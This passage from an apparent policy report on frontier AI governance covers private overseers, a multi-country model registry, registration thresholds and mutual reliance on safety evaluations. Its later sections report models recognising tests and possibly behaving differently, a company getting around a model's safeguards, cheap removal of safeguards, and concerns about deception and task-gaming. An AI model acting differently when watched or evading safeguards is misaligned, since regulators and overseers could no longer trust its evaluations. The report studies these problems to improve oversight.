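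Legal protection may be worth more than 3 to a careless developer, though, because such a developer is more likely to be sued. Protection could therefore attract companies that a saving on fees would not. Those companies would also gain the most from an overseer that let them pass without making the improvements.

Membership of existing schemes does not reliably show which developers are careful. Meta rejected the EU Code but signed the White House accord, which requires less of it. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, yet Bullock observed that the framework it published under California's law was cursory. Developers seem to decide whether to join based on what a scheme requires and what they would lose by refusing.

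Hadfield avoids the problem by making oversight compulsory. Ball relies on the lawsuits that developers outside his scheme would still face. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* accepts that this works only if the law already holds developers responsible, since private oversight otherwise has no consequences. If courts rarely hold developers liable for what their users do, protection from lawsuits is worth almost nothing, and the scheme again needs four jurisdictions out of five. Neither approach reaches a foreign developer that publishes an open model and has no assets in participating countries.

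### Would overseers compete to be lenient?

Private overseers that depend on developers' fees have an incentive to be lenient with them. Bullock expects this of the auditors that developers will hire under the Illinois law. Even without that incentive, several overseers could differ in strictness, and there is good evidence of this from American banking.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied state-chartered banks. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both use the same rules and rate banks from 1 (soundest) to 5 (weakest), based on factors such as capital, loan quality and management. Because the law fixes the rotation, a bank can't choose the more lenient examiner in a bad year. The researchers could compare the ratings each examiner gave the same bank.

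Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then reversed some of this by raising ratings more often. When federal examiners were in charge, banks reported worse loans and held more capital. Where state examiners were more lenient than federal examiners, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid.

The researchers traced the gap partly to the weight state examiners gave to the local economy, and to some extent to differences in resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. Even honest AI evaluators could produce a similar gap if they worried about harming a developer that employed thousands of people in their country.

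The study shows that examiners applying the same rules can reach different verdicts. It does not show that competition causes leniency, since the banks could not choose their next examiner. Letting developers choose their overseer would probably make the problem worse, because they could pick whichever one was already more lenient.

Ball and Hadfield both expected this objection. In Ball's plan, if the commission finds an overseer negligent and revokes its licence, all of that overseer's clients lose their legal protection. A developer could therefore lose its protection after another client of the same overseer causes a major harm, which gives it a reason to avoid an overseer it knows to be lax. Ball also suggests making overseers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, limiting how many staff come from the industry, and barring recent industry employees from overseers' boards.

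He calls the shared penalty a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use. If one overseer certified most of the frontier developers, revoking its licence would expose careful developers to lawsuits along with the careless one. Officials might therefore hesitate to revoke it, and the overseer would know that.

Hadfield replies that a lenient regulator might win more customers but would lose all of them if the government withdrew its licence. With several regulators on the market, the government would be able to do this. Regulators would also have a reason to report rivals that misled the government. She adds that the government would probably have fewer regulators than companies to watch, but this may not hold for frontier AI, where only six companies signed the White House accord. She claims only that industry would probably be no more likely to capture these regulators than public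 ones, and perhaps less likely.

These threats depend on the government noticing a lenient overseer, ideally before anyone is hurt. Rotation, as used in bank supervision, is another safeguard. A government could let developers choose their overseer for most evaluations but assign every second or third one itself. Overseers would then know that a rival might soon examine the same developer. This would weaken, but not necessarily end, the competition on price and methods that Hadfield wants. Rotation would also require a common way of reporting results. The researchers could compare bank examiners only because both groups used the same scale, whereas Ball and Hadfield want each private overseer to develop its own tests.

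## What would a registration-based design require?

Opt-in schemes cover only the developers that join, and a government may know very little about the rest. A registry is an official record that must list a developer or model before anyone may sell or use the model. A shared evaluation standard could build on that record, because each participating country would know which models exist, who is responsible for them and which tests have been run.

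### Registration as a legal tool

Hadfield, the legal scholar who proposed regulatory markets, describes registration as a formal requirement that a person, a property or a type of product be known to a government agency before it can take part legally in a jurisdiction. Agencies vary widely in how closely they examine what they register. American states record a car's owner and unique vehicle identification number, mainly so that police and courts can find whoever is responsible. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and describe its finances and risks. SEC staff may demand fuller information, but they don't judge whether the shares are worth buying. The Environmental Protection Agency goes further with pesticides, studying test data and refusing to register a product if it finds the risks unreasonable.

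In each case, failing to register is itself the offence, so a regulator that catches someone selling an unregistered pesticide doesn't have to prove that it harmed anyone.

### What developers would disclose

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a registry that would work much like the one for shares. Hadfield restated the plan in 2026. Her main argument is that governments can't inspect frontier models the way they can inspect other products. Regulators can buy a car and crash-test it, but the most advanced models usually run on their developers' own computers, and the methods behind them are secret.

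Before releasing a large model in a country, the developer would tell the national registry:

- how many operations and how much data it used in training, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the model has
- what kind of data it used and where the data came from
- which tests of behaviour and safety it has run
- what it knows about the model's abilities and risks

The model and the training data would stay with the developer. A developer that left out important facts or lied would face penalties, including the loss of its registration.

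The developer would not have to run or pass any particular test. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) set out a much more detailed design in *AI Model Registries*, which Hadfield co-wrote. They explain that licences and compulsory standards work in mature industries, where people understand the risks and know how to reduce them. AI testing had not reached that point in 2024, so they wanted governments to collect information first and write standards later. The weakness of registration is that a dangerous model could go on sale as long as its developer filled in the form honestly.

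Filings would go to the government in confidence, as tax returns do. A 2023 draft of the EU AI Act would have put details of such models in a public database, which Hadfield and her co-authors rejected to protect trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues add that published training techniques could help a careless developer build a dangerous model. Because outside researchers wouldn't see the filings, the registry would need staff who can catch misleading ones.

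### Buyer checks and suspension

The plan would bind buyers as well as sellers. Hadfield compares this with the rule that penalises employers who don't check that a new worker may legally work in the country. A hospital group that paid for an unregistered model would break the law along with the developer. The 2023 version also applied the duty to individuals, while the 2026 version applies it to commercial buyers.

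Buyer checks are most useful against foreign developers. A government can't easily fine a company that has no office or assets in the country, but it can fine its own hospitals and banks for skipping the check, so a developer that wants to sell to them has to register.

The checks also give the government what Hadfield calls an off-switch. If officials suspend a registration, buyers must stop using the model. Their software would need to look up the registration's status, perhaps every time it sent the model a request. If it checked every time, a registry outage could halt every customer at once. Software could instead store the last result for an hour, but a suspension would then take up to an hour to reach everyone.

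Governments can already stop a model by giving orders to its developer. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* describes a US bill of July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defiance. The export control directive of June 2026 in effect stopped access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide without any new law. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* reports that the directive came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. Such orders work quickly on domestic companies, but a registry can also reach foreign ones and records what officials suspended and when.

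### One model in five countries

The published proposals would set up national registries first and link them later. In an invented example, five countries, A to E, combine Hadfield's buyer checks with the rules on new versions from McKernon and colleagues. Each country keeps its own registry, and all five share a short common record for each model.

Suppose a developer in Country A is training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. It files with Country A's registry, which gives the model a shared identifier, much like a vehicle identification number. The shared record holds the identifier, the developer's legal name and an emergency contact. Country A keeps the confidential details.

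In May, Country A's institute runs the hospital test, and the model copies the patient database in 19 of 50 attempts. The institute adds the test, date, conditions and result to the common record. It also adds a fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The public can see that the test took place, but only the five governments can see the result.

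In June Countries B, C and D create national entries that refer to the identifier. The developer doesn't have to repeat its main filing, but each country adds what its own law requires. Country B registers the model on condition that the developer blocks hacking requests. Country C requires the name of a local representative. Country E creates no entry, so nobody may sell the model there.

In September the developer retrains the model, using 10% more operations. McKernon and colleagues suggest a complete new filing only when a version exceeds its predecessors by about 20% in size, training compute, training data or a dangerous ability. The extra operations alone would not require one, but the new version breaks into the hospital network in 31 of 50 attempts, 63% more than before, so the developer must file again. Each country considers version 2 separately while version 1 stays on sale.

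The 20% rule can mislead when the numbers are this small. A count of 23 is more than 20% above 19, but an unchanged model would score 23 or more in about 15% of repeat tests. Countries would have to ask for more attempts or accept some unnecessary filings.

In November a criminal in Country D uses version 2 to attack a clinic. Country D suspends it, and the common record alerts the others. The entries then look like this:

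| Country | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | On sale; developer monitors accounts | On sale while officials examine the developer's logs |
| B | On sale; developer blocks hacking requests | Suspended, following Country D |
| C | On sale | Still under review |
| D | On sale | Suspended |
| E | Not registered | Not registered |

Customers in Countries B and D can go back to version 1, which matters if a hospital relies on the model for prescriptions. The five countries share a test result and a warning, but each decides for itself. They could agree that one suspension applies everywhere. That would be faster in an emergency, but a mistaken or politically motivated suspension would also apply everywhere.

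### One central registry or several linked ones?

A central registry would be simpler for developers, which would file once and update one entry. Every country would see the same information at the same time. McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries might eventually adopt a single international registry, after matching their forms and recognising each other's registrations.

A single international registry would hold the training details of every frontier model in one place, which would make it an attractive target for spies. The United States would have to send confidential information about its companies to a body that China might help to run, and China would face the same problem with the United States. Linked national registries avoid most of these problems because the sensitive files stay in the country where the developer filed them.

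A weakness of linked registries is that the other countries rely on the first one to check the filing. A developer could file wherever officials ask the fewest questions, as shipowners do with flags of convenience. The other countries could limit this by reserving the right to see the full file when a model shows a dangerous ability, though the country holding the file may refuse on national security grounds. For rival countries, a common record with an identifier, a version history and suspension notices is probably the most that is realistic.

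### The registries that exist

China comes closest to having a working registry. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, announced in 2021 and extended in 2022 and 2023, cover services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, as well as algorithms that generate content. McKernon and colleagues (2024) report that providers must file their name, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. The government then publishes a filing number, which the provider must display.

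Chatbots face a further step, which Hadfield describes as licensing. She notes that a Chinese draft security standard of 2024 required a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank "correctly". China's system therefore combines registration with testing, while the Hadfield proposal keeps them separate. China's system also has a different main purpose, which McKernon and colleagues describe as managing AI's effect on public opinion. Other countries could link their entries to a Chinese filing number to identify a model, but they would learn little from the filing about risks from hacking or biological weapons.

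The EU's AI Act requires a developer whose general-purpose model passes 10^25 training operations to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk, and it can add a model that nobody reported. The duty to notify can apply while a model is still training, which is earlier than in Hadfield's plan, but customers don't have to check the list. The Act also provides for a separate database of high-risk systems, such as those used in education or policing. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues saw this database as mainly a contact directory.

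The United States had a similar system under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to report the results of safety tests. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

### What should trigger registration?

Legislators usually decide which models a law covers by training compute, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, weakened the case for this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He disclosed on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these included models that set new performance records. Kaplan credits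 rapid progress in algorithms.

A registry with a threshold of 10^26 would therefore have missed most of the year's models from one leading developer, though it might still have caught the strongest. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, observed that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

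Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models, and that doing so left the Hugging Face incident unregulated (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) confirms that the state's law did not apply to that hack. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, the same figure the EU uses, although McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

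A lower threshold will also become outdated. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25 in just over two years.

Another option is to base registration on the developer's size. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Accountants can check revenue and spending, and a large company would stay covered however efficiently it trained. But a revenue threshold would miss a well-funded newcomer with nothing on sale, or a laboratory that gives its models away. The July bill on shutdowns covers a developer only if it meets two thresholds, computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices and annual revenue of at least $500 million. As cloud prices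 fall, $100 million will buy more operations, so the computing threshold would rise without a vote.

Benchmark scores come closer to measuring the capabilities that worry governments. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and Anthropic has an internal version. Radar Digital gives scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 137 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 149 for its o3. A threshold of 140 would have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 but not GPT-4.5.

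OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. GPT-4.5 did better on this measure than o3 but is less capable, so a limit based on it would have applied to GPT-4.5 first. Radar Digital cautions that the two companies measure loss on different data and that evaluators obtained the index scores under different settings.

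| Trigger | When the developer knows | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Models from efficient developers |
| Revenue or spending | Each year, from its accounts | New or non-commercial developers |
| Benchmark score | After training | Models that a weak test underrates, or that hold back during a test |

McKernon and colleagues propose registering any model that crosses at least one of several thresholds, such as 10^26 operations, 10^14 tokens (pieces of text) of training data, or 10^12 parameters active at once. The operations threshold drops to 10^23 for models trained mainly on subjects such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or shown to make harm in those areas easier.

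This approach suits a registry better than a strict safety law, because registering a harmless model creates some needless paperwork, while missing a dangerous one leaves the government unaware of it. Hadfield similarly argues that the threshold should be set where the government's knowledge ends, which may be well below the level where serious danger begins. A sensible rule might combine a developer's size, Anthropic's 10^25 and a benchmark score, and let officials change each number.

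### Modified copies

Developers rarely release just one model. GPT-3 began as a family of eight and had grown to at least fifty models by 2024, according to McKernon and colleagues. They propose letting a developer register a whole family, with full details only for its most capable member on each measure. The developer would report other versions by name and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. A version released more than two years after the first registration would have to be registered under a new family, because better training methods can make a model of the same size much more capable.

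Developers would be tempted to put all their models in one family to save work. To discourage this, McKernon and colleagues would hold every model in a family to the strictest requirement that any of them triggers. A simple chatbot grouped with a model capable of expert-level hacking would then face the same requirements as that model.

Copies that another company has modified are harder to deal with. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company generally becomes responsible for a general-purpose model it modifies if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. That is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations for the five-country model. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of this, so a registry would need a separate rule for modifications that weaken safety.

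### Models that anyone can download

Suspension works poorly on open-weight models because anyone can download the parameters, and the developer can't withdraw those copies. A registry could still oblige hospitals and banks to stop using a suspended model, and these institutions could recognise an exact copy by its fingerprint. But even a small change to the files would produce a new fingerprint, and criminals would ignore the suspension.

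Hadfield gave this problem little space because, when she wrote, open models were much smaller than GPT-4. Anthropic's figures make a model's small size less reassuring. McKernon and colleagues expect open models to face higher standards before release, which is the last moment when a government can prevent harm. That would require a real evaluation and the power to refuse release, and a disclosure-only registry provides neither. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. He is right if an open model becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe, though a registry would at least give the government some warning that such a model was coming.

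### Models used only inside the company

A duty to register before public release doesn't cover a model the developer keeps for itself. Anthropic's December charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The Hadfield plan would not have required Anthropic to tell any government about the November model.

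McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do harm before release, but they chose a later registration deadline because early filings would be less accurate and would cover many experiments that end up abandoned. Other regulators require registration earlier. Drug companies must register new medicines before clinical trials, and pesticide makers must register their products before manufacturing them.

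A few laws already cover part of this stage. Kodama and Chen explain that large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that developers had to report the Hugging Face incident under EU law but may not have to report future incidents.

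A two-stage filing could close much of the gap. The developer would send a short notice when it begins a training run above the threshold, and add its test results before employees or AI agents start using the model for real work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan wants outside auditors based inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a frontier model internally to help build its successor. That delay could begin when the developer files its test results.

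### Secrecy, burden and false reassurance

Developers would object to handing over valuable secrets. When the evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company let it see a great deal. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on hidden evidence. A registry could handle sensitive filings in the same way, by publishing a summary and noting what officials have withheld. This wouldn't satisfy a developer that distrusts the officials.

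A common core file would reduce the administrative burden of registration. If five countries had unrelated registries and each required two updates a year for every model family, a developer with six model families would send 60 updates a year. With a common file it would send 12, plus any local additions each country required. Either workload would be minor for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI, but the difference might matter to a small developer. Hadfield also argues that companies should already be keeping this information for their own purposes.

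People may also mistake registration for approval, and buyer checks would make this more likely. A hospital that must look for a model in an official registry will assume that a listing is evidence of safety. American law forbids sellers of shares from claiming that the SEC has approved the shares, and an AI registry would need a similar ban. The registry should also show whether anyone independent has tested the model, with a label such as "registered, no outside evaluation".

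The power to suspend could make developers less honest. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), the business scholar Timothy Laseter warns that companies may hide weaknesses if they expect reporting them to lead to punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, where a company may discover a defect that neither customers nor regulators can see. A registry could reduce this risk by limiting a suspension to the affected version, lifting it once the developer has fixed the fault, and treating concealment as a much more serious offence than the fault.

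## When can one regulator rely on another's tests?

In the registry example, Country B read in the common record that a model had broken into the hospital network in 19 of 50 attempts, and set its conditions on that basis. A real regulator would first want to know whether Country A's testers were competent and whether they had tried hard enough to make the model succeed.

How much a regulator needs to know about another depends on whether it accepts the other's test results or its verdict. If it accepts the results, it has to trust only the other country's measurements, and it may notice a mistake when it reads the evidence. Recognising a verdict also means trusting the other authority's judgement of the danger, possibly without reading the evidence. Regulators of chemicals, IT security products, medical devices and aircraft have all faced this choice.

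### Chemical safety data

Members of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, must accept each other's test data when they assess a chemical. This applies if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* describes the binding 1981 decision that created this rule. Seven non-members, including Brazil, India and Singapore, have joined the system.

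The Test Guidelines set out the method, such as how many animals to use and what to measure. Good Laboratory Practice covers how a laboratory runs a study and keeps its records. The need for such rules became obvious in the 1970s, when American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest toxicology contractors, had fabricated data.

Each country inspects its own laboratories. Every ten years, inspectors from other countries visit the national inspectorate to check how well it does this. A country with good reason to doubt a laboratory can ask that laboratory's home country about it, and companies can tell the OECD if a country rejects valid data.

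Governments remain free to draw different conclusions from the same data. American farmers still use the weedkiller atrazine, which the EU stopped approving in 2004.

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that its chemicals programme, most of whose benefits come from this system, saves €309 million a year after costs. About two-thirds of the gross saving comes from pesticides. Companies register about 11 new ones a year, at about €21.5 million each for testing, and sell them in an average of 3.5 regions. The OECD assumes that without the system, each of the other 2.5 regions would reject 35% of the data and require companies to repeat the tests:

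11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 35% ≈ €207 million a year

The estimated saving is proportional to the 35% figure, which comes from surveys of the industries that benefit. The OECD considers that figure conservative. The programme costs only about €8 million a year, so it would pay for itself even if the true saving were a tenth of the estimate. But the saving exists because every region legally requires pesticide data, and few jurisdictions yet require outside tests of frontier models.

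### IT security certificates

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A manufacturer writes down the security properties it claims for a product, a licensed laboratory checks those claims, and a national body issues a certificate. The standard's seven levels indicate how thorough the laboratory's check was. In 2000, the members of a recognition arrangement agreed to accept each other's certificates up to the fourth level. The arrangement now has about 30 members.

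These certificates were hard to compare. Manufacturers had a lot of say over which claims were tested, and the middle levels left much to the laboratory's judgement. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a fourth-level certificate in 2002 under a profile that assumed its users were not hostile. Evaluations were also expensive, and so slow that a manufacturer might have replaced a product by the time its certificate arrived.

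In 2014 the members cut general recognition back to the second level. Above that, they recognise a certificate only if the laboratory followed a collaborative protection profile. Experts from several countries write each profile for one type of product, such as firewalls, and specify what to test. Some European countries continued to recognise higher levels among themselves. They recognised the highest levels for smart cards, for which laboratories and certification bodies share attack methods in confidence.

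### One audit for medical device makers

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States rely on the same audit of a manufacturer. It began as a pilot in 2014 and has run fully since 2017. A private auditing organisation checks how the company designs devices, makes them and handles complaints, using the international quality standard ISO 13485 and the extra rules of each country where the company sells.

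Audits run on a three-year cycle, with a visit every year. The auditor grades each fault from 1 to 5 and must alert the regulators within five working days if it finds a grade 5 fault, more than two grade 4 faults, fraud or a threat to public health. The regulators also assess the auditing organisations and send staff to watch them at work.

Regulators use the report differently. Since 2019 Canada has required it for all but the lowest-risk devices. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of a routine inspection, but can still send its own inspectors if it suspects a problem. Each country still decides for itself whether a device is safe enough to sell.

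### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators come closer to accepting each other's safety decisions. The authority in the country where an aircraft is designed certifies it, and other authorities then validate the certificate, usually after examining only selected features. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing aircraft, and it had let authorised Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf.

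The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 with a new function called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down in response to a single sensor. In Boeing's early safety assessment, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but some of the FAA engineers reviewing the system didn't know this. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

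China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, and the EU did so a day later, both without waiting for the FAA. An international panel later found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The EU's regulator reviewed the redesign, carried out its own test flights and allowed the aircraft back in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

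### Four conditions for reliance

These cases suggest four conditions for relying on another country's tests. Testers need a written protocol detailed enough that two laboratories would run much the same test, which the Common Criteria lacked at the middle levels. An authority has to accredit the testers and keep inspecting them, since a bad laboratory can claim to follow a good protocol without doing so. Foreign regulators need access to the raw data, because a summary can leave out a change like the one from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. They also need a right to refuse the results, so that one authority's mistake doesn't bind them all.

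| | Chemicals | IT security | Medical devices | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Published test guidelines | Common standard, with specific profiles for some products | ISO 13485 and national rules | Airworthiness codes |
| Check on testers | National inspectors, reviewed by other countries | National certification bodies, reviewed by other members | The regulators, jointly | The certifying authority |
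| What foreign regulators see | The study report, with raw data kept for audit | Usually a public summary | The full audit report | The features they choose to examine |
| Right to refuse | Can reject a study that broke the rules, and reach their own verdict | Can decline on legal or national security grounds | Can inspect for themselves | Can ground the aircraft or demand changes |

Even a regime that met all four conditions would need a product that stays the same long enough to test. Evaluators must also be able to test it without altering its behaviour. Chemicals meet both requirements, but AI models often meet neither.

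AISI has written that the science of AI evaluation is too young to certify that a system is safe, so countries have good reason not to recognise each other's safety verdicts yet. They may still be able to accept each other's test results, but evaluators do not yet meet several of the conditions for this.

### Prompts, tools and access

In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), the RAND researchers Paskov, Berglund and colleagues named four qualities that evaluations should have. The result should be accurate under the test conditions (internal validity) and hold under other conditions (external validity). Repeating the test should give a consistent result (reproducibility), and other organisations should be able to run it on their own equipment (portability).

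They found that existing evaluations often lacked these qualities. Rewording or restructuring a benchmark's questions could change the results substantially. On one science benchmark, scores varied across ten runs under the same conditions. They also gave an example of a result that didn't hold outside the test. Meta had checked whether its Llama 3 model complied with harmful requests, but anyone could cheaply remove the model's safeguards by training it further. A foreign regulator could therefore learn little from Meta's results about how dangerous the model would be if a criminal used it.

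Test scores also depend on how many tokens a model can use. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May 2026 AISI published hacking tests that limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit made models easier to compare, but AISI had used up to 100 million tokens in other experiments and expected scores to rise with a larger budget. If Australia ran the same tests on the same models with 100 million tokens, its scores would probably be higher than Britain's.

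A written protocol could set the token limit, but a strict one would hold back the best team. Toxicologists want every laboratory to give the same dose, while AI evaluators are often trying to find the most a model can do, which rewards ingenuity. Evaluators could instead run a fixed test for comparison, then try other methods and report those findings separately.

Developers control how much evaluators can see. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to have five business days to evaluate the company's Astra model before release. SecureBio got four days and reduced the scope of its tests. An evaluator at another organisation told NPR that outside teams often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. An AI evaluator usually has to finish before the developer's launch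 date, whereas a toxicology laboratory that had too little time could report later.

### Models that change after a test

Country B also needs to know that the model on sale is the one Country A tested. Within a month of Anthropic launching Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI tested a newer version of it. Shah reports that this version completed a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10.

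Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, because a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 11% to 60%. But the change from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding would matter to a regulator, who could not have learned of it from the name "Mythos Preview" alone. This resembles the 737 MAX case, in which a reviewer could know about MCAS but have the wrong figure for it.

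A fingerprint of the model's files would identify the tested version. But a developer can change a model's behaviour without altering those files, such as by giving it new tools, a larger token budget or different instructions. A test report would therefore have to record the whole set-up, and regulators would have to agree which changes require a new test.

### Secret tests

The OECD publishes its test guidelines so that any laboratory can follow them. AI evaluators often have to keep test materials such as hacking tasks and questions about weapons private, so they cannot meet the condition on raw data.

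The smart card arrangement is a partial solution, since a small group of laboratories can share confidential attack methods and still check one another's work. Country B could also borrow from the medical device programme and send staff to watch Country A's testers, without taking a copy of the test.

### Models that recognise a test

A chemical's toxicity doesn't depend on whether anyone is testing it, but an AI model may behave differently if it suspects a test. In a test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was being tested or acted differently as a result.

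Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring how evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), describes how the company examined the model's internal signals for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this shape a choice. A judge found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, a foreign regulator can't correct the results for evaluation awareness.

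The problem is probably worse for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model asked to break into the hospital network may do its best even if it knows the network is fake, but good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

Repeating the test in another country wouldn't reveal this error, because the model would probably recognise the test there too. To catch it, countries need to use different tests, which conflicts with the demand for a common protocol.

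Evaluators are trying to make tests harder for models to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. That was in April, before the release of Mythos 5.2, and newer models might be able to tell the difference. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need to see inside models because outputs alone are becoming a less reliable guide to dangers such as deception. Whether a regulator accepts a result would then depend on what access the testers had. It might accept a hacking score from a team that saw only outputs, but refuse the same team's finding that a model doesn't deceive its users.

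Alex Mallen of Redwood Research was more reassuring about what tests can show, telling NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

### Remedies under way

AEF-1 is the remedy closest to being ready for use. It is a set of minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, and covers evaluators' independence, their access to the model and what they disclose. Several evaluation organisations have adopted it voluntarily, and SecureBio's disclosure about OpenAI was part of this process. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, so a regulator in Tokyo could see that SecureBio had a fifth of that time and give its findings less weight.

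AEF-1 can expose poor conditions, but it can't make a developer improve them. Its rules on independence also have gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose whether a competitor of the developer owns part of their organisation, but AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. Donors to an evaluator can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

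The forum could fix most of these gaps by rewriting the standard. The hardest to fix is that evaluators may soften a report so that the developer will invite them back, a problem Bak-Coleman identifies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that only legal requirements for outside evaluation would change the balance of power.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes that evaluators working inside companies keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer and never accept payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation, the consulting firm Accenture, also promotes the company's AI tools to businesses, so it would struggle to meet the second condition. The letter also recommends that companies embed several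 evaluation organisations and let them share their disagreements, which would give foreign regulators a better idea of how uncertain a finding is.

Paskov and colleagues proposed that an EU task force of vetted independent researchers write the protocols. It would sit within one of two bodies set up under the AI Act, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts or the Advisory Forum. The Advisory Forum has a useful international connection because its permanent members include the European standards body CEN, which has a cooperation agreement with ISO. Paskov and colleagues wanted a standing group because a fixed standard would soon be out of date. More than a year later, the task force was still only a proposal.

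In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI systems and for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Galvez (2026), in *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*, reports that officials hope it will make results more reproducible and easier to compare. One official, Ng Cher Pong, warned that standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace". Another, Choy Sauw Kook, said adoption would depend on credible certification and accreditation. A standard for test methods won't provide these by itself, and the chemicals system needed inspected laboratories as well as test guidelines.

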